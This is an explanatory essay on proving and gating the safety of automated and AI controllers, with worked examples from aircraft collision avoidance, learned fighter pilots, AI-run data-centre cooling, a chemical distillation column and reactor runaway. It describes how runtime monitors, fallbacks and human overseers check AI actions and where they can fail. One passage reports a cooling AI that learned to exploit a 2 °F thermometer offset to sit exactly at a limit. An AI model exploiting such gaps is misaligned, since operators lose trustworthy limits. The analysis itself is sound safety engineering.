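The geofence tests also show how bank angle and g-load limits interact. In one test, the jet banked to 75 degrees, which requires 3.9 g in a level turn, just under the limit of 4. At 200 m/s, a turn banked at 60 degrees has a radius of about 2.35 km, so a jet heading straight for the fence has to start turning at least that far away. The model leaves out wind. A 20 m/s tailwind would carry the jet about 370 m closer to the fence during the 18 seconds it takes to turn 90 degrees, so a proof for a real boundary would need a bound on wind speed.

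### How ACAS X chooses its advice

Unlike terrain, other aircraft can move. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began ACAS X as a complete redesign of TCAS. Both systems advise the pilot, who still flies the aircraft.

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes a system designed to prevent near mid-air collisions. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. ACAS X can issue no advisory or one of 16, all vertical, which range from "do not climb at more than 2,000 ft/min" to "climb at 2,500 ft/min or more".

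The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. They attached a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to each advisory, since needless advisories distract pilots. They then computed the expected total score of every advisory at each point on a grid of states. In flight, ACAS X looks up the scores at the grid points around the current state, interpolates between them, adjusts for factors such as nearby ground, and picks the advisory with the best score.

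The table is a lot like a learned policy, because a computer optimised it for average performance and it is too large for anyone to read. Jeannin and colleagues judged that a direct proof about the table was infeasible, so they worked out separately which advisories are safe and compared the table with the result.

### Proving that an advisory is safe

A pilot who complies with an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min must accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that rate, and then climb at least that fast. Jeannin and colleagues moved a disc, 500 ft in radius and 100 ft in half-height, along the lowest path this allows. Every compliant pilot flies on or above this path, so no near collision can follow if the other aircraft is always outside the moving disc, and below it whenever the two overlap horizontally. They proved this in KeYmaera, the prover that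 Platzer and Quesel used for train control.

They wrote the safe region in two forms and proved them equivalent. One form refers to all future times, which makes the proof easier, and the other is plain arithmetic on the current state. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which revisits the same proof, explains that the first form is too slow to check in a real aircraft. Finding the arithmetic form is laborious. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work and presents a method that generates such formulas automatically.

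The size of the safe region depends heavily on what the pilot might do. Suppose two airliners approach head-on at the same height, closing at 480 m/s, and one pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min. The table shows how far apart the aircraft must be for that advisory alone to prevent a near collision.

| Assumption about the pilot | Time to get 100 ft above | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|
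| Complies at once | 5.6 s | 2.8 km |
| Flies level for 5 s, then complies | 10.6 s | 5.2 km |
| May descend with an acceleration of g/3 for 5 s, then complies | 29.7 s | 14.4 km |

Jeannin and colleagues' model allows for the last case. An autopilot that always complied at once would need only a fifth of the distance, so replacing the human pilot with one could enlarge the invariant set.

### What the comparison found

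Jeannin and colleagues checked the table's advice at all 648.6 billion grid states, assuming that the pilot responds after 3 seconds. At 97.7% of the states, the advice was safe or no other advisory would have been safer. At the remaining 2.3%, about 15 billion states, the advice was outside the safe region although a provably safe alternative existed.

In one of these counterexamples, an aircraft climbs at 3,000 ft/min while another, 1,200 ft above it, descends at the same rate. Their paths would have crossed safely, but the table advised "do not climb", which levels the first aircraft off and leads to a near collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of the time until the aircraft would meet, which the ACAS X team began to correct. In another case, the table gave no advice although the intruder was 1,000 ft above, descending fast and almost overhead. If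 the pilot then climbed for one second, even the strongest available order to descend came too late.

Most of the 15 billion cases were less alarming than this, because the proof rejected any advisory that was not safe to follow forever, whereas ACAS X can revise its advice every second. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore defines a weaker condition, under which an advisory is *safeable* if a later advisory can still prevent the near collision. With this condition, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how fast the pilot responds and how hard the pilot might manoeuvre. At another 11 to 14 billion states, no available advisory met the condition. In many of these states the aircraft are already too close for any advisory to help, so a gate that first acted there could not guarantee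 safety.

The authors call the comparison a thorough test of the table, but not a verification. It covers only the grid points, not the interpolated advice between them, and it assumes that the system knows the position and speed of both aircraft exactly. They also propose a true gate, which would check each advisory against the safe regions in flight and replace any that failed. This gate would also cover the states between grid points and could work the same way if a neural network replaced the table.

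### The other pilot

The proof assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed and has no collision-avoidance system of its own. Jeannin and colleagues defend this by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. But an aircraft on a collision course is a special case, because its pilot may also have noticed the danger and may change course. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions.

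Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped the straight-line assumption. They modelled the encounter as a game in which the other pilot can choose any manoeuvre within a limit on acceleration, even one that makes a collision more likely. They proved that, under certain conditions, the first aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids the collision. The proof does not show whether the ACAS X table would recommend that manoeuvre.

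Cleaveland and colleagues point out that nothing can guarantee an escape from a strictly more agile opponent, so the limit on the other aircraft's acceleration has to be tight enough for the first aircraft to overcome it. Assuming such a limit is reasonable between airliners, because the type of aircraft determines how hard it can manoeuvre, but much less reasonable in a dogfight.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

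Learned pilots have also flown the X-62A in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that the teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The flights began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other at 1,200 mph.

Human safety pilots could take over at any time. FlightGlobal reports that one always flies in the X-62A, and that DARPA, the Pentagon research agency behind the dogfight trials, said the safety pilots never had to intervene.

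Even if all 21 flights count and none needed an intervention, the true rate could still be as high as about 13% of flights, at 95% confidence. Hobbs and colleagues give the commercial standard for catastrophic failures as one in a billion flight hours, which is far too low a rate for any flight-test programme to confirm. A safety pilot is also a weak gate at close range, because if 1,200 mph was the closing speed, the aircraft would have covered the last 2,000 ft in about 1.1 seconds.

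In February 2026 The Aviationist (2026) reported on Have Remy, Lockheed Martin's test of a learned agent that evades missiles. The company said it had proved that autonomous agents can be "safely monitored, understood, and controlled in real time", but its evidence was a demonstration. In April the jet flew in a programme called HAVE HEAT, in which AI agents steered it towards an airborne target using live data from an infrared sensor (Kohler, 412th Test Wing). DefenseScoop (2026) counted 27 autonomous intercepts across eight flights. That count measures the agents' ability and is not evidence that a gate would have caught a dangerous command.

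The Guardrails flights come closer to a proof, but a human piloted them. Singletary and colleagues designed the gate to supervise AI pilots too, and their theorem can cover them because it does not depend on the pilot's aims. But it requires the pilot's commands to vary smoothly enough with the state of the aircraft. The theorem as stated would not cover a learned pilot whose commands jump when a sensor reading changes slightly, although a designer could smooth its output first.

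### A standard for gated autopilots

Aviation already has a published standard for this arrangement. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) covers aircraft that contain a function too complex to certify by the usual methods. It surrounds that function with an input manager, a safety monitor, a recovery function and a switch that gives control to either the complex function or the recovery function. The standard's worked examples include ground-collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot.

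The gate's components must still meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires, but the complex function need not. ASTM expects developers to be able to upgrade that function after certification with few changes to the approval. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including engineers from the FAA and Boeing, explain the reasoning behind the revision. The standard gives an architecture, and the developer must show that the model, the recovery and the boundary are right for a particular aircraft. ASTM wrote the standard with drones in mind, but it also allows a human to act as the recovery function, as in the X-62A dogfights.

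### The six questions in the air

Aircraft measure their own position, speed and attitude well. They measure other aircraft less well, and the proofs for ACAS X don't account for that error. Fairly simple models predict an aircraft's motion accurately enough. Singletary and colleagues modeled a jet as a point mass with eight state variables and still kept it within its altitude limits and geofence in every test.

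The disturbance bound depends on what the aircraft is trying to avoid. The ground doesn't move, so Auto GCAS only has to allow for wind, map errors and small differences in how the aircraft responds. An airliner's gate also has to allow for another pilot's manoeuvres, which are bounded by the other aircraft's physical limits. In a dogfight, the opponent may be just as agile and is trying to get close, so there may be no useful bound.

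A backup action exists as long as the aircraft has enough speed and working controls. The X-62A lost speed rapidly in some of the Guardrails tests, and the team suggests limiting pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. The guarantee also ends when the fuel runs out. The aircraft must land before then, which means flying towards the ground, so the gate needs a different safe set near a runway.

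The specification is very good for collisions, since distance from terrain or another aircraft is exactly what matters. It covers much less of the harm that people fear from an armed aircraft with a learned pilot, which could keep a safe distance from everything and still fire at the wrong target.

Detecting errors is harder, because the gate can't compare the predicted recovery with the actual one until the aircraft is pulling up at full strength with only its buffer left. Some errors show up sooner. A radar altimeter measures height above the ground directly, so comparing its readings with the terrain map during ordinary flight would expose a bad map or a navigation fault while the aircraft still had thousands of feet to spare.

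## Data-centre cooling under AI control

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which data centres remove with fans, pumps and chillers. In 2018 Google let an AI run this equipment directly, with a check on every action. The check was weaker than those based on a train's braking curve or an aircraft's backup manoeuvre, because Google did not show that a safe action would always remain available. It was adequate mainly because the temperature in a cooling plant changes slowly.

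### Google's system, 2018

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system, which Google built with its AI laboratory DeepMind. It replaced a 2016 tool that only recommended settings. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort, and asked whether the AI could do it.

Every five minutes the AI took a snapshot of readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. Of the billions of possible actions, the AI discarded those in which it had low confidence, then chose the most efficient one that stayed within limits written by the operators. It sent this action to the data centre, where a local controller checked it against a second list of limits before carrying it out. If the AI still broke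 a limit, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also switch from AI control to the site's conventional rules at any time.

Gamble and Gao reported that the plant used 12% less energy per unit of cooling at the system's launch than before it, and about 30% less nine months later. This is the company's own claim, and it compares the plant with its past performance, so other changes over the same months may have contributed. Google had restricted the AI to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings for more safety.

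Google's earlier and better-known figure, a 40% cut in cooling energy in 2016, drew criticism because nobody outside the company had reviewed or reproduced it, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such reported savings may be a poor guide to what other operators can expect.

### A trial in two buildings

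Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran a more careful test with Trane, a building controls supplier. They adapted Google's algorithm to two chiller plants, which make the cold water that carries heat out of large buildings. One plant served a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

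For three months at each site, the AI and the conventional rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The team excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. Under AI control, the plant used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less at the complex. Engineers had tuned the conventional controllers beforehand, so the savings over a typical plant might be larger.

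The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions, such as the highest temperature it could set on a chiller. The team could guarantee these because the AI chooses its own actions. Another 24 limits applied to the sensor readings that followed, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant. Weather and demand also affect those readings, so ten neural networks predicted the readings for the next 15 minutes. The AI discarded an action if the average of the ten predictions plus one standard deviation crossed a limit.

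Luo and colleagues judged it impossible to guarantee that the AI would stay within these 24 limits, and the building managers tolerated small violations. The AI kept to the limits most of the time and broke them about as often as the conventional controller did. Sometimes the filter ruled out every action, and the conventional controller took over. The team traced these cases to conflicting limits and worked with Trane to relax some of them.

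The filter for the 24 limits was also not independent of the AI. The same networks predicted violations and energy use, and the team retrained them every day, so each change to the AI also changed the filter. The 59 action limits and the building's own safety checks stayed separate.

### Why a list of limits is not an invariant

Every limit in the trial applied to the next action or the next 15 minutes. These limits are guaranteed to hold indefinitely only if someone shows that every later step will have at least one allowed action.

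In the trial, a rule prevented chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off was safe only if the others could provide enough cooling for that long. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, too short a period to check this, so Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules for the decision instead.

Consider a simplified data centre with two chillers that remove up to 600 kW each, and servers that produce up to 1,000 kW of heat. The cooling water must stay at or below 25 °C, and it takes 200 MJ to warm it by 1 °C, which corresponds to about 48 tonnes of water. The model is

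next temperature = temperature + (heat − cooling) × time / 200 MJ

The water is at 20 °C and the servers are producing 400 kW of heat, so the AI turns off one chiller to save energy. The other chiller can hold the temperature steady at this load, and the 15-minute prediction shows no violation. Ten minutes later a large computing job starts and the heat rises to 1,000 kW. The water now warms by 0.12 °C a minute and reaches the 25 °C limit after 42 minutes. The first chiller cannot restart for another 110 minutes, by which time the water would be at 33 °C. The 15-minute prediction first shows a violation when the water is at about 23 °C, but the violation became unavoidable when the job started.

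An invariant needs a bound on the heat load, the cooling capacity that is available and how soon, and the rate at which the water warms. The gate can then require two conditions:

largest heat load ≤ full cooling capacity

temperature + (largest heat load − cooling still running) × restart delay / 200 MJ ≤ 25 °C

The first condition holds because the chillers can remove 1,200 kW together. With a two-hour restart delay, under the second condition the AI can turn off a chiller only if the water is at or below 10.6 °C. If operators permit an emergency restart after 10 minutes, that limit rises to 23.8 °C. The original decision at 20 °C was also safe if the people who schedule the computing can promise that heat will stay below about 739 kW for two hours. While a chiller is off, the time since it stopped is part of the state, like the valve position in the water tank.

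Cooling capacity also changes. Luo and colleagues note that mineral scale, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's capacity over months to years. If each chiller in the example lost a fifth of its capacity, the chillers together could remove only 960 kW of heat, and no invariant set would exist at full load.

### Why the weaker check was enough

In the example, if both chillers stop at full load, the water takes almost 17 minutes to warm from 20 to 25 °C. A controller that acts every five minutes can act three more times before then. It can therefore correct many wrong actions, whereas a train controller can't correct the mistake of braking too late.

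A false alarm also lost only some of the energy savings, because the fallback was the conventional controller that had run the plant before the AI. But this controller was not a backup action in the strict sense, because it had no safety proof of its own and had to start from whatever state the AI left behind. If the AI has just turned off a chiller that can't restart for two hours, the conventional controller can't restart it either. Google's narrow operating range probably did more to prevent such situations than the handover did.

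Overheating also does limited damage, because servers that get too hot slow down or shut off, and a server without power produces no heat. Shutdown is therefore a safe state, as standstill is for a train, although it interrupts computing.

### What runs today

Since 2021, Meta has used a learned controller to set the airflow in some of its data centres. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that this cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average in one pilot region. It also reports that temperatures never left the permitted range and that Meta was extending the system to its other existing sites. Meta trained the controller in a physics simulation, partly to expose it to conditions missing from the historical data. Meta cites this training as its means of keeping the controller safe and does not describe a gate on each action.

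Jim Gao, who co-wrote Google's 2018 account, now runs Phaidra, which sells AI control for data centres. Phaidra (2026) reports tests on production hardware at the cloud provider CoreWeave and on an NVIDIA cluster that was training language models. CoreWeave is now extending the system across its liquid-cooled sites.

At these sites, coolant flows through metal plates attached to the chips. Thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds when a job starts, but a conventional controller responds only once the coolant warms, three to five minutes later. Phaidra's AI monitors electrical power and changes the cooling settings in under 10 seconds. Phaidra's *Liquid Cooling Agent* page reports that this reduced temperature spikes from 5–6 °C to about 1 °C. These are the vendor's figures. The AI learned in simulation, then for several more hours on the live system. That continued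 learning would be easier to accept if a fixed gate checked the AI's actions.

Operators currently run the coolant colder than necessary to absorb temperature spikes, and Phaidra proposes to save energy by running it warmer, which makes the fallback more important. Suppose the coolant must not exceed 45 °C, and large jobs cause spikes of 6 °C under the conventional controller but only 1 °C under the AI. The AI could run the coolant at 44 °C, but if it failed and the conventional controller took over, the next large job could push the coolant to 50 °C. The safe temperature therefore depends on the spikes under the backup controller, and a gate that relies on handing back control must keep the coolant at or below 39 °C. To run it warmer, the plant needs a faster backup, such as a rule that delays new jobs until the coolant has cooled.

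### Less time to react

ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research from the main American society of cooling engineers, gives time constants of 5 to 10 minutes for air-cooled servers. In tests of liquid-cooled servers rated at no more than 160 W, the chips had to slow down about 30 seconds after the coolant stopped flowing. A 1,000 W chip with the same heat capacity and temperature margin would have to slow down after about 5 seconds, although a heavier cooling plate would lengthen this.

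The loss of time is partly due to higher power density. Server racks used to draw at most 5 to 10 kW, according to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems*, while racks in liquid-cooled supercomputers draw more than 100 kW. Mission Critical's *Maintaining Cooling in a Hot Crisis* reports that even a typical air-cooled room with 5 kW per cabinet would shut down within three minutes of a power cut, and one with 10 kW in less than a minute. If the chillers stopped and the pumps kept running in a liquid-cooled hall with 100 kg of coolant for each 100 kW rack, the coolant would warm by about 15 °C a minute, 50 times as fast as in the earlier example.

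A gate that reads the sensors every five minutes cannot respond to a failure that takes 30 seconds. Some failures are also beyond what any cooling controller can handle. ASHRAE says that chillers and pumps typically have no battery backup. If the servers do, a power cut stops the cooling while the servers keep producing heat. The site then needs more batteries or has to reduce the servers' power use. DCD's *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory* reports that ASHRAE recommends adding heat capacity to the cooling system and planning to move computing elsewhere before the chips have to slow down.

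### The six questions for a cooling plant

Cooling plants have many sensors, but the readings are often wrong. Luo and colleagues found sensors stuck at one value, and others whose units differed from those in the limits. At times a chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the thermometer used for the 45 °F limit. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which delivered water at exactly 45 °F and saved energy. If a technician had then corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would have delivered water 2 °F over the limit until the AI learned to lower it.

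The heat balance is as reliable as the mechanics of braking, but a learned model may not be. In the trial, early networks made predictions from the current state alone, without using the proposed action. Their errors were still small because the conventional controller had rarely varied its settings, so the data contained little about the effects of changing them. A filter built on such a network could not distinguish a dangerous action from a harmless one. The team found the fault by testing the networks against a few dozen relationships that cooling engineers already knew.

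The heat load has an unusually good bound, because servers can't give off more heat than the power supply can deliver as electricity. The bound isn't too cautious for AI work, since *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes power peaks that approach the hardware's rated maximum. Weather is less predictable, and on the hottest days the chillers have the least capacity to spare.

For slow failures, the backup is spare chillers and then a shutdown. For fast failures, it is the chips' own protection. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* warns that this protection uses smoothed measurements and can miss the sharpest peaks, letting damage accumulate unnoticed.

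The specification is hard to write. Building managers could easily tell Luo and colleagues whether a particular situation was wrong, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. For liquid cooling, ASHRAE says that nobody has published data on how fast the coolant's temperature may safely rise, so a gate would lack one of the limits it needs to enforce. NTT, which has about 200 MW of liquid-cooled capacity, is now writing flow rates and pressure differences into its customer contracts, according to DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking*.

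A cooling plant can test its model continuously, because the electricity entering the servers, minus the heat the water carries away, should match the rate at which the plant warms. A persistent mismatch would reveal a faulty sensor or flow meter, and a chiller that removes less heat than expected at full power probably needs cleaning. This check leaves time to call a technician in a large air-cooled plant. It can also reveal slow wear in a liquid-cooled rack, but a stopped pump there needs an automatic response within seconds.

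## Chemical reactors and distillation columns

Chemical plants have used automatic controllers for decades, and at least one now lets an AI set the valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. A column may hold dangerous materials, but engineers understand it well and its liquid level usually changes slowly. Reactors are harder to gate because many reactions give off heat and speed up as they get hotter, and past a certain temperature the available cooling can't stop them.

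### An AI on a distillation column

ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, in a distillation column at Yokkaichi, Japan. The liquid level in the column has to stay steady, and the company wants to heat the column with as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Conventional controllers could not balance these aims, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, which supplies the AI.

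Yokogawa developed the learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018 (Digital Refining, *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant*). The team built a simulator from plant data and used it to train the AI. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. Then, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI set the valves itself for 840 hours without anyone having to take over. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and lasted almost a year. In March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS would formally adopt the AI. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said in 2026 that it had run for more than four years without any problem caused by the model.

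The companies also claim that the AI uses 40% less steam than manual control to hold the column's level. The comparison doesn't cover the whole plant's consumption. All these figures come from the vendor and its customer, and their accounts seem to conflict on one point. In 2023 Yokogawa cited the same AI model's continued use after the plant's shutdown and modifications as evidence of robustness. But *"A world's first" is now routine*, a Yokogawa customer story, describes a new, more stable version starting work in April 2022, just after the shutdown. Unless there was a second shutdown, the trial is weaker evidence that the model tolerates changes to the plant.

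ENEOS relied on safeguards outside the AI. Rule-based limits restrict what the AI can do, the plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic shut-offs) stay active, and operators can return to conventional control at any time. During the 35-day test, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

The companies do not claim in their accounts that the rule-based limits keep the column in an invariant set. Much of the column's safety probably comes from its slow dynamics, as in Google's cooling plants, since operators could hold the level with one adjustment every 15 minutes.

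By the usual rule of thumb, four years (about 35,000 hours) without a failure is still consistent with one failure every 16 months. That is a good record for a controller but would be a poor one for the only safeguard against an explosion.

### The layers behind the controller

A plant's ordinary control system is its first layer of protection. Most of its loops use PID control, which moves a valve according to how far and how long a reading has been off target and how fast it is changing. Many plants add *model predictive control*, which uses a model to plan several moves ahead, makes the first move, and plans again from the new readings. ENEOS's AI belongs in this layer.

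If the control system lets a reading drift too far, an alarm alerts an operator. If that fails, a *safety instrumented system* with its own sensors, logic and valves automatically shuts down part of the plant when a reading crosses a trip point, regardless of the controller's commands. It is backed up by mechanical devices such as relief valves and rupture disks, thin metal plates that burst at a set pressure. In *Real-time Machine Learning-Based CLBF-MPC of Nonlinear Systems*, Wu, Rincon and Christofides (2020) argue that the controller should also account for safety, so that it does not trigger the alarms too often.

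A safety instrumented system is a very simple gate that checks only the state and ignores the proposed action. It can give an invariant-based guarantee if the shutdown still works from every state at the trip point, and engineers have to establish this for each plant.

The layers also have to fail independently. Suppose the controller lets the level rise too far once a year, and the alarm and the shutdown system each miss one such event in 100. If their misses are independent, both fail on the same event about once in 10,000 years. If every miss comes from a level sensor they share, both fail about once in 100 years, and the second layer adds no protection.

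### Texas City, 2005

Several of these layers failed at once at BP's Texas City refinery. On 23 March 2005, during the start-up of one unit, flammable liquid overfilled a distillation tower and forced open three relief valves. The liquid flowed into a drum whose stack was open to the air, shot out of the top, and exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) reports 15 dead and 180 injured. All the deaths occurred in or around contractors' trailers, which BP had parked as close as 121 ft to the unit.

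The Board's investigators had concluded within months that BP should not have started the tower, because its level indicator, level alarm and a control valve were already faulty (Oil & Gas Journal, *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion*, 2005). A gate that relied on the same indicator would have compared a false level with a correct limit and approved more feed.

A mass balance like the one for the water tank would catch the error. In a tower 4 m across that receives 100 m³ an hour with its outlets shut, the level rises by about 8 m an hour. If the indicator shows a steady level for half an hour, either the indicator or a flow meter is wrong, and the gate should stop the feed while the tower still has room. The same check applies to ENEOS's column, where the AI aims to hold the level within 5% of its target. If the indicator there stuck at the target, the AI would detect no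 deviation.

People also have to keep the instruments working. The Board found that BP had cut budgets despite serious safety problems at the refinery, and that some key staff had worked 12-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row. The Board asked the US workplace safety regulator to require companies to review how such cuts affect safety. In 2025, that was the only one of its 26 recommendations from the accident still open. A gate's operating envelope should include a maintenance schedule, and the gate should block a unit's startup when a required instrument has failed its test.

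### Where a reactor's invariant set ends

A distillation column that gets too full can usually recover if someone stops the feed in time. Some reactors have no such remedy. Suppose a reactor gives off 100 kW of heat at 350 K (77 °C), and the heat doubles with every further 10 K. Coolant at 320 K surrounds it and removes 5 kW for each degree of difference. At temperature T,

heat released = 100 × 2^((T − 350)/10) kW

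heat removed = 5 × (T − 320) kW

At 350 K the coolant can remove 150 kW, more than the reaction releases, so the reactor can cool down. At 360 K the reaction releases 200 kW, as much as the coolant can remove. Above 360 K the reaction releases more heat than the coolant can remove, so the reactor gets hotter and the reaction speeds up. Engineers call this *thermal runaway*.

The invariant set therefore ends at 360 K, however strong the vessel is. If the vessel can survive 450 K, every temperature up to 450 K is in the safe set, but from any temperature above 360 K the reactor will keep heating until the vessel fails or the reactants run out. The heating is slow at first. If the contents take 5 MJ to warm by 1 K (about 2.5 tonnes of a typical organic liquid), a reactor at 365 K warms by 0.7 K in the first minute. About nine minutes later it is at 400 K and warming by 34 K a minute.

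The boundary moves whenever the cooling or the recipe changes, as the table shows.

| Condition | Highest temperature from which the reactor can recover |
|---|---|
| As described | 360 K |
| Coolant at 325 K instead of 320 K | 356.6 K |
| Scale on the cooling surface, which now removes 4 kW per degree | 354.8 K |
| Batch one-third larger, same cooling | 353.1 K |
| Coolant above about 331 K | None |
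| Emergency coolant at 300 K, available at once | 367.6 K |

A gate with a fixed limit of 358 K would be correct on a normal day but wrong under the conditions in the next four rows. An AI with a production target would have reason to run the reactor near that limit, because the reaction is about 74% faster at 358 K than at 350 K.

The last row shows that the backup action determines the size of the invariant set. If the safety system trips at 365 K and switches to the emergency coolant, the reactor recovers only if that coolant takes effect within about three minutes. If all cooling stops, the reactor reaches 360 K in 6 minutes from 350 K and in 18 minutes from 340 K.

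### Controllers with the barrier built in

Researchers have tried putting this kind of boundary inside the controller. Wu and colleagues add together two functions of the state. One falls as the reactor approaches its target, and the other rises steeply near states that the designer has marked unsafe. The controller may choose only moves that its model predicts will keep the sum below a fixed level, so the states below that level serve as the invariant set. (The sign is the reverse of the barrier function for the water tank, but the idea is the same.)

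The test used a simulated reactor that turns one chemical into another and gives off heat. Every 7 seconds, the controller adjusted the feed concentration and the heating or cooling to bring the reactor to 438 K. A neural network predicted the results. The unsafe region was a small set of states around 480 K where little of the feed chemical remained.

At the start of the run, the researchers raised the feed flow from 5 to 7 m³ an hour and halved the rate constant, which sets the speed of the reaction. With the original network, the reactor passed through the unsafe patch. In a second run, the controller retrained the network whenever its recent errors exceeded a threshold. It retrained the network six times in under four minutes of simulated operation, and the reactor avoided the patch.

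The second run is encouraging, but it includes a disturbance, and Wu and colleagues prove that the reactor stays in the set only for the case where there is no disturbance and the network's error is within a bound. It is also a single run, and its stated starting concentration is 1.5 kmol/m³ below a steady value of 1.22, which would make the concentration negative and so physically impossible.

The test also differs from a real runaway in two ways. It halves the rate constant, which reduces the heat released at any given state, while the dangerous error is a reaction faster than the model predicts. Its unsafe patch also has safe states on the hotter side, whereas a real runaway has none. Retraining starts only after errors accumulate, so a reactor near the edge of its invariant set could leave the set before retraining begins. Wu and colleagues suggest more frequent updates near the unsafe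 region, which would shorten this delay.

In *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, Bo, Yin and Liu (2023) use an invariant set to shape the rewards during training. If the reactor's state leaves the set during operation, they retrain the AI and use a backup table of actions to keep the reactor stable. In a sequel, *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (Bo, Agyeman and colleagues, 2023), a "Safety Supervisor" predicts the next state and corrects the action if that state lies outside the set. The second method is a full gate because it corrects the action before the reactor leaves the set. Both papers tested their methods only on a simulated reactor.

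Other researchers train the AI to avoid danger without a gate. Neto, Capron and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor*, add stability conditions during training. These conditions made control of a simulated reactor smoother, but they guide learning and do not check each action. Penalties can also fail to prevent violations during training. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025), a standard learning algorithm controlled a simulated reactor with a limit of 480 K. Each violation ended the episode and added a penalty of 100,000, but the algorithm still broke the limit once in one trial and nine times in the other. The trial with nine violations produced the better final controller. An AI that learns from its violations should therefore do so in a simulator.

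A simulator contains only the chemistry its developers know about. The 480 K limit in that study exists because a second reaction, which gives off a lot of heat, becomes significant at that temperature. The researchers could set this limit because they knew about the reaction.

### T2 Laboratories, 2007

T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive in a reactor of about 9,300 litres. On 19 December 2007, during the company's 175th batch, the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of 1,400 lb of TNT. Four people died and 32 were injured. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) concludes that the cooling failed and that the owners probably did not know about a second reaction in their recipe.

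In the first step of the process, molten sodium reacted with another ingredient in a solvent and gave off heat. Operators normally turned on the cooling water at about 182 °C. On the day of the accident the temperature kept rising, and at 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague call the owners to report a cooling problem. The reactor burst ten minutes later.

Investigators later heated the same recipe in sealed test cells. The expected reaction appeared at about 177 °C. Above 199 °C the sodium also began to react with the solvent, and the temperature rose by 1,300 °C a minute until the cells burst. This second reaction destroyed the plant. T2's chemist had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor, but none had gone above 193 °C.

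A gate with a model fitted to those tests would have included only one of the two reactions. The model could have been accurate for every normal batch and still have put the edge of the invariant set in the wrong place. The plant's record would not have exposed the error, because by the rule of three, 174 earlier batches without an explosion are consistent with a risk of up to about 1 in 58 per batch.

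T2 did have warnings. Three of its first ten batches heated up unexpectedly, and one of those was a runaway reaction. The company changed the recipe after each of the three instead of finding the cause. Later it increased the batch size by one-third, with no recorded analysis of the effect on cooling. A design consultant had recommended a formal hazard study, but investigators found no evidence that T2 did one.

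Laboratory results are a poor guide to how much cooling a full-size reactor needs, because heat production grows with the reactor's volume and heat removal with its surface area. A vessel of the same shape with 9,300 times the volume has about a twenty-first of the surface area per litre. T2's laboratory reactor needed no cooling and sometimes needed heating, whereas its full-size reactor needed cooling in every batch. For the same reason, accidents are less likely in robotic laboratories that work with very small amounts.

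Even with the right model, a gate at T2 would have had few ways to control the reaction. The cooling system had no backup components and no emergency water supply ready for use, so one stuck valve or blocked pipe could have left the gate unable to cool the reactor. The workers loaded all the ingredients at the start, so the gate could not have slowed the reaction by withholding any of them and would have had to refuse to start the batch.

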